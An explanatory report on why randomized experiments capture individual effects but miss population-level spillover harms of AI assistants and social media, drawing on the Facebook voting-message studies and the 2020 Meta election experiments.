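# Why experiments struggle to detect population-level harms from widely deployed AI

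## What a randomized trial measures and what it leaves out

A randomized controlled trial assigns people at random to receive a treatment or go without it. Researchers then compare the two groups and attribute the difference to the treatment. Drug regulators rely on these trials, and technology companies run them on their own products, where they are called A/B tests. In the past few years, researchers have also run them on AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

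Many worries about AI assistants concern what happens once most people have them. An assistant may help a job seeker write a better application, but it may also help all her rivals. People who never use a chatbot still read articles that others wrote with one. A trial that gives an assistant to some people and withholds it from others can show how it affects one person at current levels of adoption. Even a large, careful trial with correct results can leave the effect of mass adoption unknown.

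### Potential outcomes and the control group

Statisticians describe cause and effect in terms of potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a person would have with and without a treatment. For example, Y(1) could be a person's loneliness score after a month of talking to a chatbot, and Y(0) her score after the same month without it. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can compute it, because only one of the two scores can be observed. Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) builds its account of trials on it.

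A survey of chatbot users and non-users cannot by itself separate the chatbot's effect from differences that already existed between the two groups, a problem called confounding. Suppose users average 6 on a ten-point loneliness scale and non-users average 4. If the users would have averaged 5.5 without the chatbot, it added half a point, and the other 1.5 points of the gap reflect who chooses to talk to chatbots.

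Random assignment makes the two groups comparable on average. If a coin flip decides who gets the chatbot, lonely people are equally likely to land in either group, and so are people who differ in ways no researcher thought to measure. The groups therefore have the same Y(0) on average, so the control group's score estimates what the treated group would have scored without the chatbot. The difference between the groups' scores estimates the chatbot's average effect. Athey and Imbens attribute the special standing of trials to this control over who gets the treatment.

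### The assumption that other people's treatment does not matter

Writing her outcome as Y(1) or Y(0) assumes that her score depends on her own treatment and nobody else's. This is the no-interference assumption. Without it, her outcome can differ for every possible pattern of treatment across the population. There are four possible patterns for two people and more than a billion for thirty. Athey and Imbens call the assumption unrealistic in many settings. Vaccination is the classic case, since a vaccinated neighbour lowers the risk for everyone nearby. They also mention lessons that affect the classmates of the pupils who received them, and job training that changes the prospects of workers who received none.

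When participants in a trial affect one another, this interference can make the comparison between groups invalid. Interference can also leave the comparison valid but limit what the result means. The sociologist Chris Felton distinguishes these two situations in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026), a paper on the dispute over teenagers' mental health. Felton describes a hypothetical trial in which researchers recruit one pupil from each of many schools and ask half of these pupils to quit social media. No participant knows any other, so the comparison between quitters and non-quitters is sound, but every participant still spends the school day among schoolmates who are posting. In Felton's terms, the trial satisfies "sample non-interference" but not "population non-interference".

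The trial in this example answers its own question correctly. The trouble starts when readers take the answer for that of a different question, and so it pays to write down the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Let Yᵢ(own, others) be the outcome of person i, where the first entry gives her own treatment and the second gives everyone else's. Felton defines two averages over the whole population:

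- average local-intervention effect = average of Yᵢ(1, 0) − Yᵢ(0, 0)
- average global-intervention effect = average of Yᵢ(1, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0)

The rest of this report calls the local effect the *individual effect*, meaning what changes for one person when only that person's exposure changes. It calls the global effect the *population-level effect*, meaning the average difference between a world where everyone is exposed and a world where nobody is.

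In Felton's setting, the treatment is encouragement to quit social media, so a 0 for "others" means that nobody has encouraged them to quit and most of them are using it. A quitting trial therefore measures the individual effect when most other people use social media, whereas a trial that gave a new tool to its first few users would measure the effect when almost nobody else uses it.

The population-level effect is the harder of the two to observe, because it compares a whole world with the technology to one without it. Athey and Imbens concede that no randomized experiment can show what would have happened to a particular firm had it not merged, and that many questions in macroeconomics have the same problem. Nor can an experiment show what would have happened in a country that has adopted AI assistants if it had not adopted them.

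### A model with three numbers

The difference between the two effects fits in one line:

outcome = a + b × (own use) + c × (share of others who use)

Own use is 1 if a person uses the tool and 0 if she doesn't, and the share is the fraction of other people who use it, from 0 to 1. The outcome in a world without the tool is *a*, the effect on a person of using it is *b*, and the effect on her of everyone else using it is *c*, whether or not she uses it herself.

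In a trial run while a share *s* of other people use the tool, the treated group averages a + b + cs and the control group averages a + cs. Here a is the average outcome when nobody uses the tool, b is the effect of using it oneself, and c is the effect of everyone else using it. The difference between the groups is b. The population-level effect is b + c, the difference between everyone using the tool (a + b + c) and nobody using it (a). The subtraction that removes confounding from the trial also removes c, because both groups live among the same other people.

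If 100 equally qualified applicants compete for 10 jobs, each has a 10% chance. If one applicant uses a writing tool that raises her chance to 15%, the other 99 together lose five percentage points, or about a twentieth of a point each, which is far too little for anyone to notice. If a trial gives the tool to a random half of the applicants, users end up with a chance of about 12.5% and non-users with about 7.5%. The trial correctly shows that an applicant does better with the tool than without it, but half of the five-point gap comes from the control group's chance falling from 10% to about 7.5%. Once all 100 applicants have the tool, each has a 10% chance again, because there are still only 10 jobs.

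Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a job-placement programme for young, educated job seekers in France. After eight months, job seekers randomly assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have stable jobs than those who were not. But the gains faded, and they came partly from jobs that eligible job seekers outside the programme would otherwise have got, especially where jobs were scarce or most of the competition came from other educated workers. The researchers found very little net benefit overall. They could detect the displacement because they varied the share of job seekers treated across local labour markets, whereas a trial in a single market would have shown only the gain to those treated.

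The second example is the opposite case. Suppose that as assistant use spreads from no one to everyone, AI-written text fills the websites people rely on, and people's success in finding reliable answers falls from 7 to 5 on a ten-point scale, whether or not they use an assistant themselves. Then a = 7, b = 0 and c = −2. With half the population using assistants, the treated and control groups both score 6. The trial finds no effect, but the population-level effect is a loss of two points.

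| Share of others who use the tool | Job tool, user's chance | Job tool, non-user's chance | Shared harm, user's score | Shared harm, non-user's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 10% | 7 | 7 |
| Half | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6 | 6 |
| All | 10% | 5% | 5 | 5 |

A trial compares two cells in the same row. The population-level effect is the difference between the non-user in the top row and the user in the bottom row.

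Recruiting more people does not help. A bigger trial has more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists, but it still measures only b. In the second example, a trial of a million people would leave no doubt that b is zero. That would rule out the idea that an assistant harms the person who uses it more than the person who does not, but it would have no bearing on c.

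Felton compares the situation to a badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. If one resident quits, her neighbors' smoke still harms her, so a trial of lone quitters would understate what the building would gain if everybody stopped. He adds that he is not equating social media with cigarettes. The trial understates the benefit in the smoking example because b and c have the same sign, whereas in the job market they have opposite signs and the trial overstates it. If the signs are opposite and c is larger, the trial gets the direction of the population-level effect wrong.

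### What the simple model leaves out

This model is standard in research on interference. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, examine a version that economists had applied to farmers deciding whether to buy insurance, where the decision depends on whether the farmer attended a training session and on the share of his friends who did. They define an average direct effect and an average indirect effect without assuming any model, and show that in this linear case the direct effect equals b and the indirect effect equals c. They also prove that when an independent coin toss decides each person's treatment, the two effects sum to the rate at which the average outcome changes as everyone's chance of treatment rises slightly. In a linear model that rate is constant, so going from treating nobody to treating everybody changes the average outcome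 by b + c.

Real responses may not be linear. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) takes a more general approach. Once researchers have specified whose treatment can affect a person and how to summarize those treatments, her outcome can always be split into a part that depends on her own treatment, a part that depends on her exposure to other people's treatment, and an interaction between the two. The a + b + c model sets the interaction to zero, makes the exposure part linear, and uses the same coefficients for everyone.

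The most important omission here is the interaction between a person's own use and other people's use. It can be represented by adding a term d × (own use) × s, where s is the share of others who use the product. The individual effect is then b + ds, which changes as adoption spreads, and the population-level effect of universal adoption is b + c + d. For example, a messaging app is worthless to its only user but nearly indispensable to someone whose friends all use it, so sound trials in the app's first and tenth years would give different results. Thresholds cause a similar problem, because a harm that begins only when 60% of people use a product will not appear in anything measured at 20%.

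Researchers usually can't recover c from an ordinary trial by picking out the participants whose contacts all happened to get the treatment, because there are too few of them. For a person with 20 contacts, each assigned by a fair coin, the chance that all 20 receive the treatment is about one in a million. Karwa and colleagues prove that if the assignment ignores who is connected to whom, and researchers assume nothing further about the shape of the response, the sample they need for the all-or-nothing comparison can grow exponentially with the number of contacts. Trials that assign whole groups, or that vary the treated share between groups, reduce this problem but have drawbacks of their own.

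### Four ways other people's use reaches a person

This matters in practice only if c is far from zero. Felton describes several ways this could happen and warns that his list is incomplete.

Peers are one way that other people's use can harm someone. If heavy use makes a teenager's friends anxious, and anxiety spreads through friendships, she becomes more anxious even without an account of her own. If her friends have moved their social life online, she is also cut off from them if she quits and they don't. This second effect belongs partly to the interaction term, because it hurts only those who abstain.

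Effects also spread through markets. When more people have a tool that helps them compete, the number of jobs, customers or university places often does not grow, and when many people change what they offer at once, wages and prices move. Economists call a change an equilibrium effect when it comes from how everyone else adjusts once many people are exposed. The displacement among the French job seekers is an example.

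Institutions adapt as well. Felton gives the example of newspapers. If gloomy stories travel further on social media, editors commission more of them, and even a reader who has left every platform finds a gloomier newspaper. Adaptation can also reduce harm, since widespread use may push companies to remove harmful material or create demand for apps that limit screen time.

Participants also see content that other people share, as when a friend holds out a phone to show them a post. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler form, in which a person whose feed an experimenter has switched to date order still sees what her contacts pass on, much of which an algorithm chose for those contacts.

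Felton describes these mechanisms but does not estimate their size. Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further and expect trials of social media to err mostly towards zero, though they grant that overestimates can occur. This expectation is reasonable for harms that spread by contagion or shared content, because b and c then tend to have the same sign. It does not apply to tools that help people compete, where trials are more likely to overstate the benefit.

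Knowing b is still useful to a person deciding whether to take a month off social media, or a parent deciding whether to allow it, because they will act alone while everyone else carries on. Felton and Bak-Coleman et al. both say the individual trial is informative for such decisions, but a legislature considering a rule for everybody needs to know b + c.

### Personal and ambient exposure to AI

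In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) distinguish "personal" from "ambient" exposure to AI. They borrow the terms from research on air pollution, where scientists separate the amount of a pollutant that one resident breathes in from its concentration in the city's air. Personal exposure is a person's own deliberate use of AI tools. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions, other people and shared content, whether or not they choose it. They point out that people who don't use AI can still be exposed to it. Someone who has never used ChatGPT may still have an algorithm decide her insurance claim or set her place in the queue at an emergency department.

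In a trial of a chatbot, the control group has no personal exposure but has the same ambient exposure as the treatment group, so comparing the two groups cancels out its effect. (In this model, "others" has to include hospitals, insurers and publishers as well as private users.) Parikh and colleagues also see a problem with the treatment. A chatbot adapts to each user, so "a month with a chatbot" is a somewhat different treatment for each participant, and b becomes an average over many versions of it.

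The paper lists several limits to the analogy between AI and pollution. AI can help as well as harm, and moderate use might do good where heavy use does damage. A person scrolling through health advice selected by an algorithm is exposed to possible benefit and harm at once. Researchers can compare a polluted city with a clean one because polluted air stays roughly where it is, but one update to a model can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no health effects. It also reports finding no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

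An argument from epidemiology explains why the ambient part is so hard to see. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), Geoffrey Rose distinguished the causes of cases, which explain why one person falls ill and her neighbour does not, from the causes of incidence, which explain why a whole population has so much of a disease. He argued that when everyone in a population is exposed to a necessary cause, studies that compare its members will miss that cause and find only what makes some of them more susceptible. For example, researchers suspected that soft drinking water raised deaths from heart disease. Within Scotland, where all the water was soft, local death rates showed no relation to it, but across the United Kingdom, where the water varied, the two were clearly correlated.

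The epidemiologist Michael Marmot made the same point about smoking in *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001). If everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, smoking would not show up as a cause of lung cancer there. A factor can also explain little of the variation in who gets a disease and still cause nearly all the cases. In a long-running study of British civil servants that Marmot cited, age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer mortality, although 95% of the lung cancer deaths occurred among smokers.

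Rose was writing about observational studies. A randomized trial can create the variation they lack for some exposures but not others. If everybody in a population smokes, an experimenter can persuade some people, chosen at random, to stop, but she cannot change the water supply for one resident at a time. Personal AI exposure is like smoking in that an experimenter can vary it between individuals. It also still varies a good deal without an experiment. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, while 73% of those without a high school diploma used AI rarely or never, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Ambient exposure is more like the water supply, so researchers have to compare populations with one another or with their own past. A long-standing weakness of such comparisons, which Marmot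 also notes, is that the people who fall ill in the exposed population may not be the ones who had the exposure.

### Why most of the evidence comes from social media

Nearly 5 billion people use social media, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, and in northern Europe the share passes 80%. Researchers ran their large experiments after the platforms had reached roughly this scale, when they could no longer find a control group of non-users who resembled everyone else. Instead, they paid or persuaded existing users to leave for a few weeks, or altered one feature of the feed, while the rest of the network kept running. These experiments have produced many careful estimates of b when s is already high. The estimates are harder to interpret because leaving a platform may not undo the effects of years spent on it.

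Trials of AI assistants are newer than trials of social media, and mostly shorter. Parikh and colleagues liken them to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. Researchers have therefore had the most practice with this problem on social media, where a few studies have tried to measure how treating one person affects her friends.

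## The 2010 Facebook voting message

One of these studies took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, tested whether a message on Facebook could get people to vote, and whether it would also bring out the friends of those who saw it. Every adult in the United States who opened Facebook that day took part, about 61 million people. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

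- **Social message** (60,055,176 users). A box at the top of the news feed encouraged the user to vote. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so.
- **Informational message** (611,044 users). These users saw the same box without the pictures of friends.
- **No message** (613,096 users).

Users who saw their friends' faces clicked "I Voted" more often than users who saw the box without them (20.04% against 17.96%). Some may have clicked only to look like voters, so the researchers also checked public state records of who had voted. They matched about 6.3 million users in 13 states to these records, working with groups of users rather than individuals to protect privacy.

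Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher in the social-message group than in the no-message group, or one additional voter for every 256 people who saw the message. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, was 0.17 points. Measured by button clicks alone, the effect of showing friends' faces would have appeared five times as large.

The informational message had an estimated effect of 0.00 points, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that plain reminders are useless. Both groups in that comparison were small, and the standard error of 0.28 is compatible with an effect of about half a point in either direction.

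### From 0.39 percentage points to 340,000 votes

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, explain how the team turned these percentages into votes. The 13 states had about 40% of the country's registered voters, so 6.3 million matched users there correspond to about 15.75 million nationwide. That gives:

- direct effect: 0.39% × 15.75 million ≈ 61,000 votes
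- effect through close friends: 1.8% × 15.75 million ≈ 283,000 votes

Bond and colleagues report that the message produced about 60,000 additional votes directly and 280,000 indirectly through friends, for a total of 340,000. This total excludes any effect on users whose details did not match a voting record, for example because of a nickname or a typing error, so the true number could be larger.

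The 1.8 points are the combined effect of a user's close friends seeing the social message. For each close friend who saw it, a user was 0.224 points more likely to vote, and the total implies about eight close friends per matched user. Having one close friend see the message had less effect than seeing it directly, but most people had several close friends who saw it.

Comparing users who saw the message with users who did not would have detected the 60,000 votes but missed the other four-fifths of the total. Users in the control group saw no message, but about 98% of their Facebook friends saw the social one, so friends raised turnout equally in both groups. In the a + b + c model, the comparison gives b (0.39 points) and cancels out c (about 1.8 points). Bak-Coleman and colleagues use this experiment as their example of an effect on society more than five times as large as the effect on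 individuals.

National statistics would not have revealed the effect either, because the 340,000 votes amount to 0.14% of the voting-age population, while turnout rose by 0.6 percentage points between the 2006 and 2010 midterms. Even so, a change of this size can decide a close race. Walsh (2019) notes in *Experiments in Social Media* that candidates won two seats in the Vermont House of Representatives by a single vote each on the day of the experiment.

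Both totals are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect is roughly 10,000 to 110,000 votes. Although the experiment had 61 million participants, only about 63,000 of the matched users were in the control group, and the size of the smaller group limits how precise a comparison can be. A similar rough calculation for the friend effect gives a range of under 100,000 to nearly 500,000 votes.

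### How the researchers estimated the friend effect

Friends tend to vote alike. According to *Yahtzee*, a paper on the method that matched users to voting records, this may be because people choose friends who share their interest in politics, because friends influence each other, or both. Random assignment rules out the first explanation and other confounding. If people whose friends saw the message vote more than people whose friends did not, and the difference is larger than chance would produce, the message's effect has spread between friends.

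The political scientist David Nickerson had already tested whether an appeal to vote spreads between people, using the smallest possible network, a household with two registered voters. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes how canvassers delivered either an appeal to vote or an appeal to recycle at the door. Nickerson then compared turnout among the housemates who had not come to the door. The recycling appeal ensured that both groups of households contained someone who would open the door to a canvasser. He found that the appeal to vote could spread to the housemate.

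The average Facebook user had 149 friends, many of them barely acquaintances, so Bond and colleagues ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site. A separate check showed that the pairs who interacted most were the most likely to be close friends in real life. At each level of closeness, the researchers compared friends of users who saw the social message with friends of users who saw no message.

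The effect on actual voting was near zero for most friendships and distinguishable from chance only for the closest fifth. The researchers called this group close friends, though they describe the cut-off as arbitrary, and the average user had about ten of them. Other Facebook friends slightly affected whether a user clicked "I Voted", but had no detectable effect on whether the user voted. Close friends probably had more influence because they also see each other in person. Bond and colleagues think face-to-face contact plausibly accounted for some of the influence they measured.

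If the message's influence spread partly offline, the list of Facebook friends only approximates the network that mattered. Aronow and colleagues show in simulations that missing ties bias estimates of this kind. A person who seems to have no friend in the treatment group may have one whom the list omits. If the treatment spreads to her through that friend, her outcome makes the unexposed group look more like the exposed one. The 2010 estimate also leaves out any effect on spouses and colleagues who were not on Facebook.

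The total of 280,000 also assumes that every friend counts equally, because it multiplies a per-friend estimate by the number of friends. A user with ten close friends had about a one-in-ten chance that any of them was in the control group, and less than a one-in-two-hundred chance that two or more were. The per-friend estimate therefore comes almost entirely from people with exactly one close friend in that group. The total is too low if the first friend to vote matters more than the tenth, and too high if friends matter only when nearly all of them take part. Assigning whole clusters of friends to the same group would have tested this more directly.

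### A flaw in the significance test

To test whether the friend effect could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled who had received which message many times, keeping the network and everyone's recorded vote fixed, and recalculated the effect each time. In 95% of the shuffles, the effect fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points. The real estimate of 0.224 was outside that range.

Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, found a flaw in this procedure. Suppose a user saw the message and voted. A reshuffle may move her to the control group while leaving her vote unchanged, which is correct only if the message had no effect on her. But the same experiment had found that the message did affect the people who saw it. The procedure therefore tests whether the message affected anyone, when the question was whether its effect spread to others. In simple cases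 that Athey and colleagues worked out, a test of this kind could give false positives 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Their solution is to choose some users as "focal" units, hold their messages fixed, and reshuffle only other people's. If a message affects only the person who sees it, no reshuffle can change how a focal user votes, however strong that effect is. The approach lowers statistical power, because the test uses only the focal users' outcomes.

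The criticism makes it harder to rule out chance, but it does not show that the friend effect was zero. Bond and colleagues report simulations in which their method kept false positives low. The distortion also disappears as the direct effect approaches zero, so it may have been slight here, where the direct effect was only 0.39 points. But the estimated friend effect was not far outside the range of chance, and it depended on an arbitrary definition of a close friend. Repeating the experiment was a better way to check whether the effect was real.

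### The 2012 follow-up

Jones and colleagues did so on the day of the 2012 presidential election. Dean Eckles, one of the critics of the 2010 analysis, was a co-author.

In 2010, users who saw the banner at the top of the page could also see feed posts about friends who had voted, so the researchers could not tell which had worked. In 2012 they varied the two separately, assigning 96% of users to both, 2% to the banner alone, 1% to the posts alone and 1% to neither. They then matched 15.1 million users to voting records in the same 13 states. Some users in the banner group also got a phone notification, which drew extra people to Facebook, so comparing only users who had logged in would have been biased. The researchers therefore included every matched user, even those who never opened Facebook that day, which diluted the measured effect.

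Turnout was 74.08% among users assigned to both and 73.91% among those assigned to neither, a difference that chance could explain. Adjusting for whether each user had voted in 2010, which reduces noise, raised the estimated difference to 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44).

To estimate the friend effect, they accounted for each user's own treatment and compared people with the same number of close friends, because people with more friends are more likely to have one in any given group and may also vote more or less often. Each additional close friend assigned to the banner raised turnout by about 0.10 points, outside the range of −0.09 to 0.07 that contained 99% of the reshuffled results. The feed posts had no detectable effect on friends. Aronow and colleagues, a group that also includes Eckles, think this analysis corrected the problems of the first.

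| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Users matched to voting records | 6.3 million | 15.1 million |
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| Effect per close friend | 0.224 points | 0.10 points |
| Close friends per user | about 10 | about 5 |
| Estimated direct votes | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated votes through friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

The effect per friend fell by more than half between 2010 and 2012, although the stricter definition of a close friend in 2012 should, if anything, have raised it. Some fall was to be expected, because a presidential election leaves fewer people to persuade and the 2012 figure includes people who never logged in. In both years, most of the estimated additional votes came through friends, about 80% in 2010 and 67% in 2012. That agreement makes it more likely that the friend effect is real, but its size remains uncertain.

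### Why the same method would struggle with trust

States record who voted, but nobody records who trusts courts or newspapers. To study whether a platform slowly erodes that trust, researchers have to survey people. Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, warn that surveys can produce biased answers, or estimates that hold only for the people who choose to respond.

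Surveys are also small. If half the population trusts the courts, a survey of 5,000 people in each group estimates the difference between the groups with a standard error of one percentage point, which is ten times the effect of one close friend in 2012. A platform could still change the feeds of millions of randomly chosen people, but researchers would measure trust for only a few thousand of them.

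Facebook also had a list of who was connected to whom, and the message's effect spread mainly through close friends. Distrust may pass between friends too, but it can also spread through news coverage, the conduct of politicians and posts by strangers. The method used in 2010 would detect only the distrust that passed between listed friends.

The timing also helped, because the message appeared on election day and the polls closed that night, leaving little time for anything else to change in response. Effects on trust are harder to isolate because trust changes over years, during which platforms, newspapers and friendships change too.

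Total turnout is also a simple sum of individual votes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that some social harms do not work this way. Political polarization, for example, depends on how groups regard each other, so adding up separate effects on individuals may not capture it.

The 2010 researchers were encouraging people to vote, which most people consider good. Walsh reports that the university's ethics board waived consent after the researchers argued that the risk was minimal and that asking people might change how they behaved. Researchers would find it much harder to get approval for a treatment they expected to damage trust. This is another reason to study existing users who give something up, as several of the 2020 studies of Facebook and Instagram did.

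## The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election experiments

Ten years after the voting message, the company now called Meta let outside academics run a much wider set of trials on Facebook and Instagram. Around the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers changed or removed parts of the platforms for randomly chosen volunteers, then surveyed the volunteers about politics. Several of the changes greatly affected what people saw and how much time they spent there, but hardly any had a detectable effect on their political attitudes.

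The academics Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team and picked 15 colleagues, who designed the studies with Meta's researchers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) sets out the terms. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block any result. The academics took no payment, and they registered their plans before the data were available. The participants had agreed to take part, unlike the Facebook users studied in 2010.

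Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as an independent observer. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and transparent, but that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

### What the five experiments changed

| Treatment | Participants | Length |
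|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 Facebook users | 3 months |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users | 3 months |
| Account deactivated | 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users | 6 weeks (control group: 1 week) |
| No political ads | 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users | 6 weeks |

**Chronological feed.** Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to decide which posts a user sees first. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed the treatment group the newest posts first instead. According to Iyer, these users spent much less time on both platforms. They spent some of that time elsewhere, including about 2.2 extra hours on TikTok and 5.6 on YouTube over the whole study. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content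 fell by almost half.

Another treatment removed every reshared post from the feed, because posts go viral when users pass them on. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. But according to Iyer's figures, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user in the United States, and the treatment group spent 64% more, so removing reshares cut time by only about 5%.

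**Fewer like-minded sources.** Nyhan and colleagues tested the idea that people on Facebook live in echo chambers. They used a Facebook classifier to estimate the political leaning of each user and of the friends, pages and groups whose posts the user saw. The median US user got 50.4% of their content from sources that shared their leaning and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning. Only about 7% of what they saw was political.

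The researchers demoted posts from like-minded sources in the treatment group's feeds as far as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. On a typical day, a treated user saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. Posts from the other side made up part of the difference, but posts from sources with no clear leaning made up more of it. Uncivil content fell slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81% of views. Treated users clicked on, liked and shared the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate, and their time on Facebook barely changed.

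In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts. A random 27% of participants could earn $150 by staying off one platform for the six weeks before the election. The others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so the trial measures the effect of five more weeks away. Most people complied, and the treatment group's daily use fell by about 83% relative to the control group. People who left Facebook spent roughly 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, which is about a quarter of the time the control group spent on Facebook's app.

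In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) replaced some users' political ads with other ads for six weeks. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week, but the median user saw only nine. Campaigns mostly showed ads to their own supporters, and asked for money more often than they tried to persuade.

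### What happened to political attitudes

All five experiments measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party and its supporters than towards the other side. None found a significant effect on it. Users with a chronological feed were also no less divided on issues, no better or worse informed, and no more or less likely to vote. Removing reshares had no detectable effect on trust in the media, confidence in political institutions, belief in the election's legitimacy or support for political violence.

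In the like-minded trial, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each of eight main attitudes. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The researchers also checked 272 effects in subgroups, such as strong conservatives or people with little digital literacy, and found none that were statistically significant.

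The deactivation and advertising trials have narrower intervals on some outcomes:

| 95% confidence interval | Affective polarization | Perceived legitimacy of the election | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook | −0.062 to 0.000 | within ±0.04 | within about ±1.6 points |
| Leaving Instagram | −0.064 to 0.003 | within ±0.04 | within about ±1.6 points |
| No political ads | within ±0.043 | within ±0.043 | within about ±0.7 points |

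The first two columns are in standard deviations. (The advertising paper prints its turnout bound as "0.0069 percentage points", but this is almost certainly a share of voters, which makes it 0.7 points.)

People who deactivated Facebook took part in politics less, by 0.167 standard deviations, mainly because they stopped posting about it and signing petitions online. They also knew less about recent news, by 0.098 standard deviations, but may have been slightly better at spotting false stories. Removing reshares also reduced participants' news knowledge. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that people who deactivated reported feeling slightly better, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

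Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Donald Trump by an amount equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. The confidence interval excluded zero, but after the team corrected for testing many outcomes at once, the effect fell just short of the significance threshold they had set in advance.

### How much a null result excludes

A null result means the data are compatible with no effect. They are also compatible with every other value inside the confidence interval, so a null result rules out effects large enough to matter only if the interval contains none of them.

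These intervals are narrow by ordinary standards. In the deactivation trial, college graduates outscored other participants on news knowledge by 0.54 standard deviations, several times the size of any effect of leaving Facebook. If a few weeks away from Facebook had made the typical participant much less hostile to the other party, the trial would have detected it.

But political hostility also changes slowly. Both Allcott papers cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Leaving Facebook for five extra weeks reduced it by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations. That estimate is not significant after correction, but it would equal about a year and a half of growth, and the confidence interval includes reductions equal to as much as three years of growth. The bound of 0.12 in the like-minded trial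 equals nearly six years. An effect could therefore be too small for these trials to detect and still be large compared with the annual growth in polarization.

Similarly, every turnout interval in the table includes an effect as large as that of the 2010 voting message, 0.39 percentage points. Removing political ads had no significant effect on donations, but the researchers note that their interval includes effects large enough for the ads to have paid for themselves.

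The samples also limit the results. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the deactivation study, and about 53,000 of them agreed to take part and were willing to leave the platform for $150. The researchers weighted the final sample to resemble users in general, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. The study excluded people who were unwilling to leave for that amount, and they may be the ones the platform affects most.

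### Why the nulls do not extend to a change for everyone

Even a perfectly precise estimate from this trial would not show the population-level effect. In 2020, about 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month. Roughly 5,400 of them, or one in 43,000, were in the group that left it for six weeks. Their absence could not noticeably change what their friends posted, which stories newspapers ran or how candidates campaigned. The trial therefore measures b but not c.

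The researchers acknowledged this limit, writing that "our design cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", the economists' term for effects that run through a whole system. In the deactivation paper, Allcott and colleagues explain that if many people left Facebook, or if it disappeared, people might get their information in other ways and media outlets might cover different things. Similarly, a ban on political ads could lead campaigns to seek voters elsewhere, which they had no reason to do when the experiment removed the ads from a few thousand feeds.

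Guess and colleagues also acknowledged that the algorithm could still affect users with a chronological feed through their friends' posts. They suggested that, to prevent this, a trial might have to assign connected people to the same feed.

Nyhan and colleagues also could not measure what years of Facebook use had already done to their participants, or what a change in their feeds would do over years. They reduced like-minded content because adding it seemed unethical, and they warn that adding it might not have the opposite effect. An echo chamber might harden someone's views in a way that leaving it does not undo. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between recent and long-standing users. This is some evidence against a large effect of accumulated use, though newer users had also spent years in the same country, with the same news and politicians.

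### Meta's reading of the results

When the first four papers came out in July 2023, Meta published its own account, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs. Clegg wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. He also said they challenged the common claim that resharing drives this polarization.

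Clegg acknowledged that the questions were "not fully settled" and that the papers would not end every debate. He also described the trials accurately, since changing these features for one person for three months did not detectably change that person's attitudes. But readers are likely to take a sentence about what platforms *cause* as a statement about the country, and no trial compared a country with these features to one without them.

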